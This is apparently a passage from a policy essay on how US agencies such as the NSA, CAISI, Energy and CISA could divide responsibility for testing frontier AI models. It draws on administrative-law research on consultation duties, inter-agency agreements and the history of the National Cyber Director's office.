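Eric Biber (2012), a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in a reply to Freeman and Rossi that there will always be questions about how far to combine decisions on different issues. Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies usually solves the problem. They accept that some mergers make sense, but give several reasons to expect few good ones.

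The first is political. Congressional committees rarely give up an agency they oversee, and the agency's staff and clients defend it too. During the debate over financial reform that led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, some people proposed merging the securities and futures regulators, but Congress kept both. The House science committee would protect CAISI in a similar way, because its members have an interest in a testing centre they can oversee.

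A merger can also move a dispute inside one organisation without ending it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug investigations continued, and GAO concluded that they could lead to duplicated work and endanger officers. If the NSA absorbed CAISI, someone would still have to decide which results its classified and unclassified teams could share. Developers might also be less willing to deal with CAISI's evaluators if those evaluators worked for an intelligence agency.

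Congress sometimes deliberately separates two functions. For workplace safety, one agency writes the standards and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears employers' challenges. The June order instead combines two roles in the NSA director. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors would add a check on the director without changing which agency leads.

Freeman and Rossi prefer to improve the way agencies work together. They describe several kinds of consultation, from weak to strong:

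- A law may simply allow one agency to consult another.
- It may require consultation but leave the lead agency free to ignore the advice.
- The lead agency may have to answer the advice publicly. Under the pesticide law, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency must publish timely comments from the agriculture and health departments along with its response.
- The lead agency may have to follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise. The federal energy regulator can reject certain recommendations on hydropower licences only if they conflict with the law, and it must publish its findings.
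- The lead agency may need the other agency's agreement. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste without the Environmental Protection Agency's approval.

The NSA's duty to consult in the June order is the second kind. Such duties can be powerful when courts enforce them. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency that ignores the advice of wildlife officials risks losing a lawsuit and even penalties. But the June order creates no right to sue, so the NSA director risks much less by ignoring advice.

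Trump could strengthen the duty without Congress, since a president can require consultation within the executive branch. He could order the NSA director to answer CAISI's findings in writing, in a classified document if necessary. This would add little delay and leave evidence for an auditor if the director turned out to be wrong. Requiring CAISI's agreement would be riskier, because a disagreement between the two agencies could use up the whole 30-day access period.

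### The National Cyber Director as a precedent

Congress has already tried to fix unclear leadership in cybersecurity, a related field. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. The National Security Council later told auditors that the senior director of its cyber directorate had taken over the duties, according to Defense One's *Watchdog calls for White House cyber director* (2020). So the duties were still formally assigned to an official, though a less prominent one.

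GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found it unclear which official was ultimately responsible for coordinating the national cyber strategy and holding agencies accountable for it. GAO counted 23 federal bodies with some part in cybersecurity. CyberScoop reported that the strategy's implementation plan also did not identify the resources needed for 160 activities. The council's staff neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's advice to update the documents.

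GAO's conclusion matched a March 2020 recommendation from a congressional commission on cyber policy, which wanted a National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President. MeriTalk noted that the commission's two chairmen were among the members of Congress who requested the audit. They were therefore hardly neutral about the answer, but the missing resources were a problem regardless of who requested it.

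Congress created the office in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which it passed over Trump's veto (he had objected to other parts of the act). Because the director's job was now established by statute, a national security adviser could no longer abolish it by reorganising the White House staff.

In March 2021, GAO's *Federal Government Needs to Urgently Pursue Critical Actions* called the new post an essential step forward but found that critical risks remained in supply chains, the workforce and emerging technologies. In one GAO review, none of the 23 agencies had fully adopted basic practices for managing risks in technology supply chains. This is weak evidence against the office, because it had no director yet, but it indicates how much work the statute had left for others.

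The first director resigned in February 2023, less than two years after he started. The White House published a new cyber strategy the next month. GAO reported in April that the strategy's goals were a good foundation but needed further development. The office was still working with agencies on a plan to carry out the strategy. An acting director was filling in, but GAO warned that a key leadership role was vacant, according to FEDweek.

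The statute therefore settled GAO's first question by making clear which official was supposed to coordinate cyber policy. It did not guarantee that anyone would hold the job for long or that agencies would carry out the strategy.

The office's record in 2026 is similar. Sean Cairncross probably owed his influence as much to his standing in the White House as to the statute. Congress can't make a president rely on an official whose post it created, and the law did not stop Trump from giving much of the same subject to Jay Clayton's task force. The office did outlast Cairncross, whereas the coordinator's post disappeared in 2018.

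Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that a law about coordination may also blur responsibility and make agencies behave more like independent commissions. Shah thinks presidential oversight could limit this problem. A statute on AI testing would therefore need to specify which decisions belong to the agencies and which the president can change.

### Four proposals for who should lead

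**A statute for CAISI.** Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a basis in law. In 2024, before CAISI had its current name, committees in the House and the Senate each approved a bill to do the same for the Commerce Department's AI testing, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

A statute would keep a commerce secretary from closing CAISI and might make hiring easier, but it would not necessarily bring more money. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and pays for it in another, so even a bill authorising the figure Obernolte suggested, about $100 million a year, would depend on a later appropriation.

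The main objection is that if a bill only established the centre, the White House could still force out its director and stop its reports, as it reportedly did in 2026. Congress would also have to require publication of certain findings, and preferably require the NSA to exchange results with CAISI.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a mandatory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. A developer could not release such a model without complying, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did.

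The bill would draw on the Department of Energy's scientists and computers, and evaluators would no longer need a company's permission, a change no executive order can make. It is the only one of the four proposals that clearly combines testing authority with the power to impose penalties.

A shortage of testers at Energy could hold up every new frontier model, and the bill as introduced does not appear to set aside a specific sum for the work. Energy also has less experience with offensive hacking than the NSA. Unless Congress changed the other agencies' roles, developers might have to deal with three testers instead of the current two. The bill's supporters could reply that developers would at least know whose approval matters.

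In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a report calling on the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector and CISA the lead agency for cyber threats to it (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres, chips and the systems that developers use to evaluate models.

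Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA already manages eight other sectors and is used to security problems that affect several industries. The designation can give companies access to security software, threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free of charge. This would be more useful to a small AI company with valuable weights and few security staff than to the largest developers, who can pay for their own.

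Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a bureaucratic turf war over any formal lead for AI security. He is probably right, because Treasury and Commerce have taken more prominent roles under Trump. A more basic problem is that this proposal mainly protects AI companies from attackers. It would not clearly make CISA responsible for finding out whether a company's own model is dangerous. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved both kinds of risk, and a sector lead would have had a much clearer duty to help Hugging Face than to investigate OpenAI's agents.

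Hayden thinks that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, but perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology, which would be simpler than creating a new one. CISA would then have a less obvious claim to lead on AI, and the report's main goal is for CISA to lead.

**An industry body.** Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed a self-regulatory organisation, which members' fees would presumably fund. It would then not depend on small appropriations, as CAISI does, and could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies.

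But the companies paying for the standards would also have to follow them, so they would have a reason to keep them lenient. Large developers might accept expensive standards because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them. Competitors that agreed on when to release their models might also need assurance that they weren't violating antitrust law, which the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department both enforce. A government agency could reduce these risks by approving the rules, but Congress or the president would still have to choose the agency.

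| Proposal | Lead | Power over developers | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | CAISI | Voluntary testing, unless Congress adds more | $10 million a year now; Obernolte has suggested about $100 million | Not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Compulsory testing, with large fines | Apparently no dedicated sum | Not law |
| AI as critical infrastructure | CISA | No new power to test models | CISA's budget, unless Congress adds to it | Proposal from an advocacy group |
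| Self-regulatory organisation | AI companies, perhaps with a government supervisor | Depends on membership rules or a new statute | Probably members' fees | Proposal from a think tank |

These proposals partly cover different jobs, so Energy could run compulsory tests while CISA protected data centres and an industry body wrote audit standards. Naming a lead for each job would be more useful than naming a single "lead agency for AI", because no agency has the staff or legal powers to do all of them well. If Congress can pass only one of the proposals soon, the CAISI bill would cause the least disruption, since the centre already has the agreements and some of the staff. The bill would need to require the centre to publish and exchange results, for the reasons above.

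### Written agreements between agencies

The NSA and CAISI can divide the work without waiting for Congress by signing a memorandum of understanding, which sets out who does what and which information they will share. Agencies begin most joint policymaking voluntarily, without a formal requirement from Congress or the president, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

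Freeman and Rossi describe several agreements that would be useful models. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case against a company over prescription drug advertising. A 2005 agreement lets the energy regulator request confidential trading data from the futures regulator and specifies who else may see it. The NSA and CAISI need similar rules, because developers will worry about where their test results go.

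There is also a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2010, before CISA existed, the Defense Department and Homeland Security agreed to coordinate their planning and appoint senior staff from each department to work together under the NSA's auspices. The arrangement shows that officials from a civilian department and an intelligence agency can work in the same place without merging their organisations.

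An agreement on frontier models could be short. It should give each developer one person to call and specify which team tests a model first. The 2024 memorandum gave agencies 30 days to share their results, but that is too slow when the government has a model for at most 30 days. Five working days would be more useful. The agreement should also name an official to settle disputes quickly, and the National Cyber Director is a sensible choice.

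The two agencies' testing teams should share their results but keep some of their tests separate. If they use the same questions, they risk making the same mistakes, and a team that sees the other's results before finishing its own tests may stop looking too early. Each team should therefore record its findings before comparing them. The agencies could still share the paperwork and the secure copy of the model, which would reduce the burden on developers without making the second set of tests less useful.

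Courts generally can't enforce these agreements, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. The government had no single database of the agreements when Freeman and Rossi wrote in 2012, so even Congress might have trouble finding out what agencies had promised each other. An NSA–CAISI agreement may already exist without outsiders knowing.

The approval of power lines on federal land shows how an agreement between agencies can fail and how they can improve it. Nine agencies signed one in 2006, after Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate their reviews, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed another, which moved the main coordinating role from Energy to the agencies that managed the land or regulated the project. It also set clear timelines and created a single record for all the reviews. Freeman and Rossi thought the second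 agreement might be more likely to work because the White House's environmental council took part in the negotiations.
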